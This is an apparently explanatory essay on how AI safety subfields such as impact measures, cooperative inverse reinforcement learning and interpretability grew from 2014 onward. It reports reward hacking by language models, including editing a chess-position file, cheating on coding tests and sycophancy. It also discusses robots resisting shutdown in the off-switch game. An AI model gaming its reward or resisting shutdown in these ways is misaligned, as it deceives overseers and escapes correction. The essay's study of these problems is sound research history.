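# How pre-paradigmatic subfields of AI safety became productive research programs

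## What a pre-paradigmatic field is, and where AI safety stood in 2014

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. It became a distinct field in about 2000 and was still tiny in 2014, when two institutes did nearly all of the work. Since then, parts of it have grown into fields with hundreds of researchers. These include interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI systems), scalable oversight (how to supervise systems on tasks that people cannot fully check), testing systems for dangerous abilities, and AI governance. Other lines of work from the same years stayed small, or continued within ordinary machine learning until people stopped thinking of them as safety research.

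Most of this work concerns neural networks. A neural network is a computing system, loosely inspired by the brain, made of many simple units with adjustable numbers on the connections between them. Training adjusts those numbers, using many examples, until the network does its task well. A language model is a system, now a large neural network, that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word. Alignment is the property that safety researchers most want these systems to have. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or group, which may be all of humanity.

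People in AI safety often call the field "pre-paradigmatic". *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematics of idealized agents, explains that researchers roughly agree on a cluster of problems but not on the concepts, theories or methods for addressing them. In some subfields, such as interpretability, researchers disagree about whether the label still applies.

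### Kuhn and Lakatos

The term "pre-paradigmatic" goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science. One of Kuhn's examples is the study of light before Newton. Some writers thought light was particles given off by bodies, others that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others that it involved something the eye itself sends out. Because they shared no common ground, each writer rebuilt the subject from its foundations and argued with rival schools as much as they studied light. Researchers without a paradigm also couldn't tell which facts mattered. Early compilers of electrical phenomena, for example, almost never recorded that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the effect looked mechanical.

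Electricity also shows how a field gets out of this state. One school in the early eighteenth century thought that electricity was a fluid. This idea poorly explained much of what people already knew about attraction and repulsion, but it led them to try storing the fluid in a bottle, which produced the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked, and this was the most effective argument in winning electricians over to his theory. The theory still did not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn thought it did not have to, because an achievement founds a tradition if it is impressive enough to draw people away from competing schools and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to work on.

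Kuhn called such an achievement a paradigm, but he also used the word for several other things. In a 1969 postscript, he renamed this narrower sense "exemplar", meaning a solved problem from which newcomers learn how to do the job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and provides the standard for judging proposed solutions.

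Researchers then do what Kuhn called "normal science". They stop debating fundamentals and solve puzzles, confident that a solution exists and that only their own lack of skill could keep them from finding it. Some results don't fit, and Kuhn called these anomalies. Scientists usually set them aside or wait, and they are often right to do so. For decades nobody could derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity, until in 1750 someone found out how to apply the existing one. But scientists lose confidence when troublesome anomalies accumulate, or when one casts doubt on something their everyday work relies on, such as a common instrument. Kuhn called this a crisis. It may end in a revolution, in which a new exemplar replaces the old one.

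In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed evaluating research programs, which are whole series of theories that share core assumptions. A program is progressive if its successive theories predict facts that neither its rivals nor common knowledge would lead anyone to expect, and at least some of the predictions come true. The standard example is Halley's use of Newton's mechanics to predict a comet's return decades ahead. A program degenerates when it predicts nothing new, or when its predictions keep failing and its defenders explain the failures afterwards. Lakatos considered Marxism degenerating because it had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialized country, and Marxists accounted for Russia after the event. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* stresses,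 he held that a degenerating program can recover, so his verdicts were provisional.

### Why a field with a practical goal fits neither account

Kuhn wrote that pressing problems such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. Natural scientists make fast progress partly because they can leave such problems alone, whereas engineers and many doctors have to work on what is urgent, whether or not they have the tools. AI safety researchers are in the engineers' position, so a paradigm could hurt their field as well as help it. Kuhn observed that a paradigm can insulate a community from important problems that can't be reduced to puzzles. A safety field could therefore become very good at solving a tractable puzzle and drift away from the danger it was founded to address.

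Journals, societies and university posts are also weak evidence that a field has a paradigm. In the natural sciences they have usually appeared with a field's first paradigm, but Kuhn made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist to serve an outside need. He added that by his own day these marks of specialization had become prestigious in themselves. So a safety field can have conferences and hundreds of members and still lack an exemplar.

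Lakatos's test has a different problem. It suits theories about nature, but much safety research produces methods, such as a procedure for supervising a model, and a method can work without predicting anything surprising. When the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, the most important success is that the catastrophe doesn't happen, which is difficult to use as evidence.

Policy research is even further from both models. It produces analyses, proposals and draft rules. Governments adopt or ignore these for reasons that may have little to do with their quality, and a rule that takes effect changes the behavior that the analysis described. Kuhn left it open whether any part of social science had yet acquired a paradigm. Requiring one of AI governance would hold it to a standard that economics or law might not meet.

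AI safety can reasonably aim for a research program in a looser sense than Lakatos's, meaning a line of work in which later results use earlier ones and a new researcher can find a next problem. Four signs make it possible to observe this in each case.

1. Outsiders can take up the problems. Someone who has never met the founders can read a paper or an agenda, see what to try, and start.
2. Researchers share an object of study or a set of tools. It may be a particular trained network, a dataset, a piece of software or a mathematical formalism, so long as two groups can compare what they find.
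3. Researchers agree on what counts as a result. A proof meets this condition, and so does a measurement that a skeptic could repeat.
4. Later work uses earlier results, in the sense that it would have gone differently without them. A polite citation is not enough.

The first three signs correspond to the three functions of an exemplar, and the fourth keeps the part of Lakatos's test that a practical field can meet. The signs have to be applied more loosely in policy work, where the shared object may be a law or a supply chain and the standard for a result will be less strict. None of the four measures whether anyone is safer. They also describe growth without explaining it, and looking at other fields helps to explain it.

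### What earlier fields suggest

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) is the closest thing to a systematic comparison. Luke Muehlhauser had earlier run one of the two institutes that made up AI safety in 2014. He wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as it looked in mid-2016. He read or skimmed more than fifty book-length histories. He studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly, and he warns that his impressions of the other cases are even more likely to be wrong.

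Muehlhauser's main finding is that people who want to build an academic field pay for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centers, and that this often works. Bioethics is the most striking case. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84 percent of schools did. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, foundations and public funders had spent roughly $10 million to $20 million on the new field, including its first two major institutes. When government commissions and courts then needed experts on medical ethics, bioethicists were ready to advise them, while doctors had neglected the subject. Muehlhauser thinks the funders did the obvious things and got lucky. The case is useful for AI governance because bioethics gained its influence by being the available authority at the right moment, without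 anything much like a Kuhnian exemplar.

Law and economics, the economic analysis of legal rules, comes closer to having a paradigm. Its founders had a method they could apply to one area of law after another. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, remembered the early days as "just like knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat". Money and organization also mattered. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended training seminars run by one academic entrepreneur, Henry Manne.

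Outside events drive some fields much more than others. Neoliberal economists had been developing their ideas for decades when the stagflation of the 1970s discredited the dominant alternative, and their policies happened to suit wealthy donors. American environmentalism was less planned. The share of Gallup respondents who wanted more government attention to pollution rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970, and the movement grew mostly on small donations. Geriatrics, by contrast, owes much to one foundation, which had put $451 million into it by 2012.

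Two fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, hardly grew. Cryonics is the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposal to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. Muehlhauser found that advocates of both courted a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and spoke dismissively of the established scientists in neighboring fields, the cryobiologists and the chemists. Those scientists resented the attention and shut the newcomers out. Cryobiologists changed the bylaws of their professional society to keep cryonicists from joining, at least according to a history by a cryonicist. When the US government set up a large nanotechnology program, it mostly left out Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology.

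Muehlhauser himself doubts how much this proves. Perhaps both fields stayed small because their central claims are hard to believe. People in both fields had bad manners and made doubtful claims, so these two cases can't show which explanation is right. The more encouraging finding, "often works", is also weak evidence about the odds of success, because he picked his cases partly for the quality of the available histories, and people seldom write histories of fields that never got going.

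### AI safety around 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the older of the field's two institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 under another name. Its original aim was to build a safe advanced AI, and it turned to studying the dangers only later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the other, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) recounts its history through its closing. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) estimates that the two institutes together spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of the field's spending, and that the field's spending roughly doubled the next year. The estimate covers only organizations that explicitly worked on existential risk from superintelligent machines, so it leaves out computer scientists who studied, for example, software verification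 for other reasons.

A headcount for 2014 is harder to find. The earliest figure in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* is about 30 technical researchers in 2017. MIRI, still the largest group at the end of 2016, had seven research fellows at that point. The number of technical researchers in 2014 was very probably below 30. The Future of Life Institute and AI Impacts both started that year, according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) uses a database of events in the field's history and shows the same pattern, with almost no events until 2012 or 2013 and a burst from 2015 to 2017, although its counts partly reflect how thoroughly the compilers searched each period.

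These few people shared a worry more than a field of study. I. J. Good had argued decades earlier that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so might improve itself until it far surpassed human intelligence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added that high intelligence is compatible with any goal, and that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Together, these claims mean that a capable system with a trivial goal, like making as many paperclips as possible, could take over resources that people need to live. As GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) explains, the fear was that the machine would pursue exactly the goal its makers had programmed, and that this goal would be slightly wrong.

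Few academics outside the two institutes had engaged with any of this. Oxford's submission to the REF, the British assessment of university research, described a lack of rigorous academic work on the problem before Bostrom's book. Oxford was claiming credit for the book, so it had an incentive to understate earlier work, but GiveWell also found that mainstream computer scientists had given the problem limited attention before an open letter in 2015. Bostrom's book, meanwhile, drew press coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. The field looked uncomfortably like molecular nanotechnology, with a famous popular book, little technical work and unconvinced scientists in the neighboring discipline.

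Neural networks had improved very fast since 2012, as better hardware let researchers build much larger ones. This outside development favored AI safety, but the field had barely begun to use neural networks. AI Impacts describes the work of 2014 as split about evenly between FHI, which studied large strategic questions about humanity's future, and MIRI, which had a technical agenda with little emphasis on neural networks.

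By the four signs, the field scored low in 2014. Its common object of study was imaginary, a perfectly rational agent that maximizes expected value, and an outsider with a background in machine learning had nothing to run an experiment on. MIRI could check its mathematics by proof, but no comparable standard existed for claims about how fast a machine might become superintelligent. Only the fourth sign was partly present, since arguments did build on one another in what Burden calls a largely theoretical period. Steve Omohundro, for example, had argued that almost any goal-seeking system would come to protect itself and acquire resources, and Bostrom generalized his argument.

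## The research agendas of 2015 and 2016, and what became of the problems they listed

The people worried about superintelligence courted scientists in neighboring fields, whereas cryonicists and advocates of molecular nanotechnology had alienated theirs. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a long-weekend conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and theorists such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The organizers kept journalists out. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific committee included the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft.

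*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists research topics, drawn up with input from the participants. The list first appeared in 2015, with an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook, so the list came from well inside the discipline.

The short-term half covers unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, and four problems in computer science, among other topics. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means making sure those requirements are the right ones. Security is protection against attackers, and control is people's ability to correct a system that is already running. The example for validity is a robot vacuum cleaner meant to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can dump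 its dirt on the floor and clean it up again, forever. The long-term half covers the same four problems for systems that surpass people at most tasks, including the question of how to design a system that doesn't resist shutdown. The list included many reasons to work on these problems but few experiments that researchers could run.

Elon Musk soon gave the institute $10 million, and nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that 37 of them won about $7 million in total. That is roughly four times what AI Impacts estimates the field spent in 2014, although the winners had up to three years to spend it and many of them worked on other subjects. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $1.5 million for a research center at Oxford and Cambridge and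 $136,000 for a study of human control over weapons. Grace (2015) announced a smaller grant in *New funding for AI Impacts*, $49,310 toward a single part-time researcher.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to this first big grant round in AI safety so that the institute could fund every proposal the reviewers thought strongest. It was pleased with the round but noted that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out, perhaps because the grants were small for the effort of applying. It suspected that this was partly why deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Deep learning was about to become the dominant approach in AI.

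The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant program helped connect people. Dario Amodei reviewed applications for Open Philanthropy, and Paul Christiano won one of the grants. A year later, both co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which gave machine learning researchers specific problems to work on.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior that results from poor design. They deliberately left superintelligence aside because they thought extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation and weren't needed to discuss accidents productively.

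Most of the examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" involve reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The paper sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective, may know the right one but be unable to check often enough whether it is being met, or may choose correctly and still get bad behavior from the learning process. The paper identifies five problems this way and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

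| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | A first experiment they suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster route | Move a block through a room of vases, with a new layout every time |
| Reward hacking | Shut its eyes, if the reward is for seeing no mess | Build worlds in which an agent can distort its own perception |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone like a candy wrapper, because it can rarely ask the owner | Show the agent its reward in only 10% of episodes |
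| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Build a set of toy worlds with many kinds of avoidable catastrophe |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Train a speech recognizer that knows when it is unsure about an unfamiliar accent |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" scoped all five problems for the same readers at the same time, which makes their later histories a useful but imperfect comparison, since some problems had a head start. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had sizable literatures in 2016, and Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five. Reward hacking and side effects had been studied much less. Scalable oversight later became a field of its own, and the other four developed in different ways.

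### AI Safety Gridworlds

The next year DeepMind tried to give these problems a common set of tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced several worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. In several of them, the agent loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Three of the eight authors, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, had attended the Puerto Rico conference.

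Each world has two scores. The agent sees the reward, and only the researchers see the "performance function", which measures what they want. If the two are identical, the world tests robustness, such as whether an agent copes when a lava lake shifts by one cell. If they differ, the world tests what happens when the designer has left something out of the reward.

Two standard learning agents did badly. In a boat race that pays 3 points for each arrow tile crossed in the right direction, both went back and forth over one tile instead of sailing round the track. In another environment, they put a bucket over their heads, which made every tomato plant look watered. In a third, their average scores were about −73 and −79 when the lava moved.

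Leike and colleagues wanted a resource that would do for safety what ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, had done for image recognition. The grids did become a shared object of study. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them first among its benchmarks, and researchers were still adapting them in 2026. But no field formed around them, probably in large part because of their design. A better ImageNet score was useful in itself, whereas a high score on a few toy grids matters only if the method also works on other problems. Leike and colleagues warned that tuning an agent to their hidden scores would not be progress. They had also tailored each score to its own grid, so researchers had no general measure for testing a general method.

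### Side effects and impact measures

One of the grids shows the side-effects problem in its simplest form. A box stands between the agent and the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a longer route and push it sideways, which lets the agent push it back later. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid for language models, reports that the short route earns 45 points and the long one 43. The short route's hidden score is only 35, because the researchers deduct 10 points for a box in a corner. An agent that sees only the reward will therefore take the short route to save two steps, leaving the box stuck.

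A designer could forbid that particular push, but real environments contain too many vases and boxes to list. An impact measure is a general penalty for changing the world. The obvious version penalizes any difference from the starting state, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalized this way would also resist changes made by nature or by other people. A better version compares the world with how it would look if the agent had done nothing. Leike and colleagues found that if doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, this agent may achieve its goal and then undo the benefit to bring that outcome back.

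Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), looks at options instead of objects. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals that it never actually pursues. For each goal $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less, if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did its best at that goal. With $a_0$ meaning "do nothing", the penalty is

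$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\right|.$$

The agent then maximizes its ordinary reward minus a multiple of this penalty.

For example, a single auxiliary goal could give one point for every step the box spends on its starting square, with each later step discounted by a further 10%. Ignoring the end of the episode, the goal is worth 10 points if the agent does nothing. Pushing the box into the corner reduces that to 0, so the penalty is 10. After a sideways push, the agent needs five moves to get the box back, so the goal is worth 5.9 points and the penalty is 4.1. With enough weight on the penalty, saving two steps no longer justifies pushing the box into the corner. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the change, it penalizes large gains as much as equally large losses, which also discourages the agent from collecting power it doesn't need.

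Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that agents avoided side effects in small gridworlds even when the researchers drew the auxiliary goals at random. This surprising result is close to what Amodei and colleagues had asked for.

Few people built on it, apparently for three reasons. First, the method needs an estimate of the best achievable outcome for every auxiliary goal, which is easy to get on a grid and hard almost anywhere else. Second, someone has to decide how much impact is too much, and a useful agent often has to change a great deal. Third, and probably most important, the surrounding technology changed. Leike and colleagues had already noted that people could teach an agent which side effects they dislike. Language models made this much easier, since they learn a good deal about vases and furniture from human writing and people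 can correct them in words. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the same penalty in work on supervising AI.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

An agent that knew what people wanted would not need a general rule against side effects. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to learn what people want by observing their behavior and inferring the reward that would explain it. Russell had worked on the method since the 1990s, and it appears in the 2015 priorities. He also led one of the grant round's projects on how machines could learn human values.

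Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley modeled value alignment as a two-player game. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a set of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, a rule for how actions change the world, and a reward that depends on a parameter θ. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ, so the human has an incentive to teach the robot what they want and the robot has an incentive to learn it.

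The game is precisely defined but takes a lot of computation to solve. The standard method treats the two players as one planner who must choose what the human would do for every possible θ. With five human actions and ten values of θ, there are 5^10, or nearly ten million, combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor and the need to assume a perfectly rational human. In its solutions, the human behaved like a teacher and the robot interpreted the human's actions as lessons.

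The framework's best-known result concerns the off switch. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI had shown how hard it is to fix the problem by giving shutdown a value. As Burden explains, a system resists shutdown if the value is too low and tries to provoke it if the value is too high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the robot unsure of its goal instead. Suppose it thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and the human allows the good plan and stops the bad one, the average is 5. In general, with *U* for the value of the plan and a human who always decides correctly,

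$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0),$$

so waiting is never worse for the robot than deciding alone.

Critics attacked the assumptions behind this result. Humans make mistakes, and in the example the robot does better to ignore a human who decides wrongly more than three times in eight. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a robot might also refuse to shut down if its programmers had given it mistaken beliefs about the possible goals. Yudkowsky objected that the incentive to defer disappears once the robot has learned all it can from people, because it then gains nothing by waiting for them. The theorem shows that uncertainty can make a robot defer, but it doesn't show how to keep the robot uncertain about the right things.

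Today's developers train systems on goals learned from people, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward to people's comparisons of outputs. RLHF shares the premise of the Berkeley work but doesn't use its game. It grew out of a separate line of research on learning from human ratings, so it would be generous to credit Berkeley with the method. The usual form of RLHF also fits a single reward and then maximizes it, without the uncertainty that made the robot in the off-switch game wait.

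### The return of reward hacking

In 2016 work on reward hacking was mostly theoretical, apart from a few striking cases such as the video game that inspired the boat race. Simple agents in simple environments seldom had anything dangerous to exploit. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the problem had been neglected because an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way.

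RLHF changed this, because a language model can learn to score well on the fitted reward without giving people what they want. One example is sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they like to hear, which OpenAI had to deal with in its own chat models in 2025. Companies then began training "reasoning" models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a test. Passing the test by cheating may be easier than writing the code. In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues told such models to beat a strong chess program, and some of them edited the file that held the position on the board. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported similar cheating on programming tasks the same year.

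These cases came from commercial models that outsiders can't retrain, so Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, went back to DeepMind's grids and turned them into text. They told four models which moves were possible but not what the goal was. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells, as the agents of 2017 had done, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 completed its laps.

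Some of this looks more like confusion than cheating. GPT-5-mini's loop earned 9 points of visible reward, while the model that completed its laps earned 24. In an environment where a supervisor punishes a shortcut only when present, the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. Qwen3 got one high safety score by accident, because it mistook the tile that can halt the agent for an item to collect and walked into it.

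The training experiments are better evidence. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, that reward rose, but the hidden score failed to improve and sometimes fell. The models were already capable enough to find a strategy that earned reward, and they settled on it before finding a safer one. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, did the same, and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't help. The 2017 experiments on toy agents had thus become relevant to commercial products nearly a decade later.

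### Safe exploration, distributional shift and the bibliometric record

Roboticists already had their own reason to care about safe exploration, since a robot that learns by crashing is expensive. Their usual approach gives the agent a second signal, called a cost, and trains it to maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. Ordinary agents need such a limit. In one of DeepMind's grids, an island where water destroys the robot, both of the 2017 agents stepped into the water more than 100 times before they learned to reach the goal. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a benchmark called Safety Gym, in which simulated robots have to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas, and treats such work as a normal part of reinforcement learning.

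Mainstream researchers took up a narrower problem than the one in *Concrete Problems*. Safety Gym's designers specify the cost functions. Amodei and colleagues were more worried about environments such as a power grid, where designers can't list every catastrophe in advance and the agent has to foresee some of them itself.

Distributional shift had been a topic in statistics and machine learning for years before 2016, and researchers now use the term across so much of machine learning that it no longer identifies safety research. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) omitted it from the search terms for robustness work for this reason. Robustness research grew most in a neighboring subject, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. One group of 4,406 papers was almost entirely about these. *Concrete Problems* mentions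 them only in passing, and their founding papers date from 2014 and 2015, so the agenda explains little of that growth.

Demand from outside AI safety helps explain why the problems in *Concrete Problems* fared so differently. Roboticists needed safe exploration, almost everyone who deployed a model had to deal with distributional shift, and AI companies needed to stop reward hacking once it appeared in their own products. Nobody outside the field had a comparable need for a general measure of side effects. Timing and audience can't explain the differences, since the paper introduced all the problems together.

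Two bibliometric studies, which count and map publications, offer a partial check on this account. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019. They found rapid growth after 2015, mostly in interpretability, and very little work on reward hacking, which fits this account. They also found few papers on safe exploration and distributional shift, but those counts are misleading because the search counted papers on safe exploration only if they also contained "AI", and papers on distributional shift only if they contained "artificial intelligence". Many papers in robotics and statistics contain neither term. This kind of search misses work on subjects that the mainstream has absorbed, so a low count could mean either absorption or neglect.

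Toner and Acharya avoided part of this problem by using a map that groups papers according to which ones cite each other. They kept eight clusters, containing 15,197 papers in total. Three clusters concerned robustness, two interpretability and three reward learning. A cluster is good evidence that a literature exists and that the researchers in it read one another's work. It doesn't show why they did the work, and a citation may be only a courtesy. Toner and Acharya also warn that some research on reward learning is probably in clusters for ordinary reinforcement learning, where their method would miss it. Neither study searched for work on side effects, so the evidence that this work declined is weaker than the evidence for the other lines of research.

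## Interpretability to 2021, when a small group studied one image model

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not list interpretability among its five problems, although Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, was already working on interpretability at Google Brain. At the time, most researchers who studied image networks used saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer. Olah and a few colleagues wanted to know what the parts inside a network do, and they spent years studying a single network.

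### From pictures of neurons to circuits

A neuron is one of a network's simple units, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. Researchers say a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. An image network arranges its neurons in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer.

One way to learn what a neuron responds to is to collect the photographs that activate it most, but if they show dogs, the neuron could be responding to fur or to the lawn. Feature visualization creates a picture instead. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert start from random noise, then repeatedly calculate how changing each pixel would alter the neuron's activation and adjust the pixels to raise it. Whatever appears in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire more.

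Simply optimizing a picture to activate a neuron produces fine-grained noise that activates it strongly but looks like nothing recognizable. Researchers had been working on the problem since 2009. They can penalize fine detail, or shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly at every step so that only robust patterns survive. They can also use a second network to keep the picture realistic, but then it is hard to tell which parts came from the network under study.

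A single generated picture can still mislead. For one neuron, it suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and his co-authors generated several pictures and optimized them to differ from one another, they found that the neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar color and texture.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined such pictures with estimates of how much each neuron contributed to the network's answer. A user could see that a detector for floppy ears helped the network answer "Labrador retriever", which is more informative than a patch of highlighted pixels. Olah and his co-authors conceded that the available methods for estimating contributions were unreliable. As a use in safety, they suggested that people who train a model by rating its outputs might also rate how it reached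 them, to train it to be right for the right reasons. They warned that this could instead teach the model to look good in the interface and fool its users.

These pictures showed what a neuron responds to but not how the network computes that response. In 2018 Olah began tracing neurons back through the weights, the adjustable numbers on the connections between neurons. He continued this work at OpenAI with a small team called Clarity.

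### InceptionV1 as a shared specimen

The network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Google researchers had trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In Distill, the online journal that published its work, the team explained that it chose InceptionV1 for its size. The network has about 10,000 neurons, which is a lot but few enough for a group of people to go through one by one.

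Researchers could build on each other's findings because they studied the same network. Each neuron had a fixed label, such as 4e:55, so any two researchers could load the same weights, examine the same neuron and argue about what they saw. DeepMind's gridworlds also gave researchers something in common to study, but their designers had built them to pose particular problems. InceptionV1 had learned its features in training, so researchers could discover things in it that nobody had designed.

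In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage of the early layers. These figures depend on the team's own judgment of what counts as understanding. Olah also said that no one yet fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though the reason was unknown. Success with such a network is weak evidence that others can be interpreted. Olah mentioned in his talk that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed to have few meaningful features.

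### The three claims of "Zoom In"

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out what the team thought it was finding. The team modeled the essay on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of them survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The team thought it worth stating a strong version of its own view even if part of that view also turned out to be wrong.

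1. **Features** are the basic units of neural networks, and people can understand them. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Often it is just one neuron.
2. **Circuits** are sets of features joined by weights, and people can understand these too.
3. **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

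Many researchers doubted the claim about features. Some had published evidence that image networks rely mainly on texture, or that the neurons people can interpret matter less than the ones they can't.

The claim about circuits was newer, and one of the best examples is how InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads. Over several layers, one pathway detects heads that face left and another detects heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to both. If this account is correct, removing the detector for right-facing heads should make the network misclassify only animals that face right. Olah reported in his talk that the network did misclassify right-facing animals without that detector.

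Universality had the least support, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several networks of different designs. The claim matters because, if it is true, researchers can build a catalog of features that also applies to the next network. If it is mostly false, they have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that companies stop replacing them every year.

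### The case for curve detectors

The team's most thorough work was on ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each fires at curves in a particular orientation, and together they cover roughly the full range of orientations. The team chose them because they fall between edge detectors, which everyone accepted, and detectors for things like ears or faces, which many people doubted. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves.

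1. Pictures generated to activate the neurons reliably contain curves.
2. So do the photographs that activate them most.
3. The neurons respond to artificial drawings of curves near the expected orientation, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
4. When someone gradually rotates a photograph, one neuron stops firing as the next one starts.
5. The incoming weights spell out a method for detecting curves. Simpler curve detectors in the previous layer excite the neuron if they have a similar orientation, at every point along the curve, and inhibit it if they have the opposite one.
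6. Later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. A person who sets the weights by hand, following this account, gets neurons that behave much like the originals.

Several of the first four tests come from research on animal vision. The last three depend on reading or setting the weights, which is far easier in an artificial network than in a brain.

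The hand-written version is probably the strongest of the seven, because a wrong explanation of the weights can sound plausible but is unlikely to produce a working copy. Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata and colleagues, shows that the resulting detectors approximate the model's own for curves of many sizes and orientations. The copy captured the main method but did not handle color and texture as well as the original.

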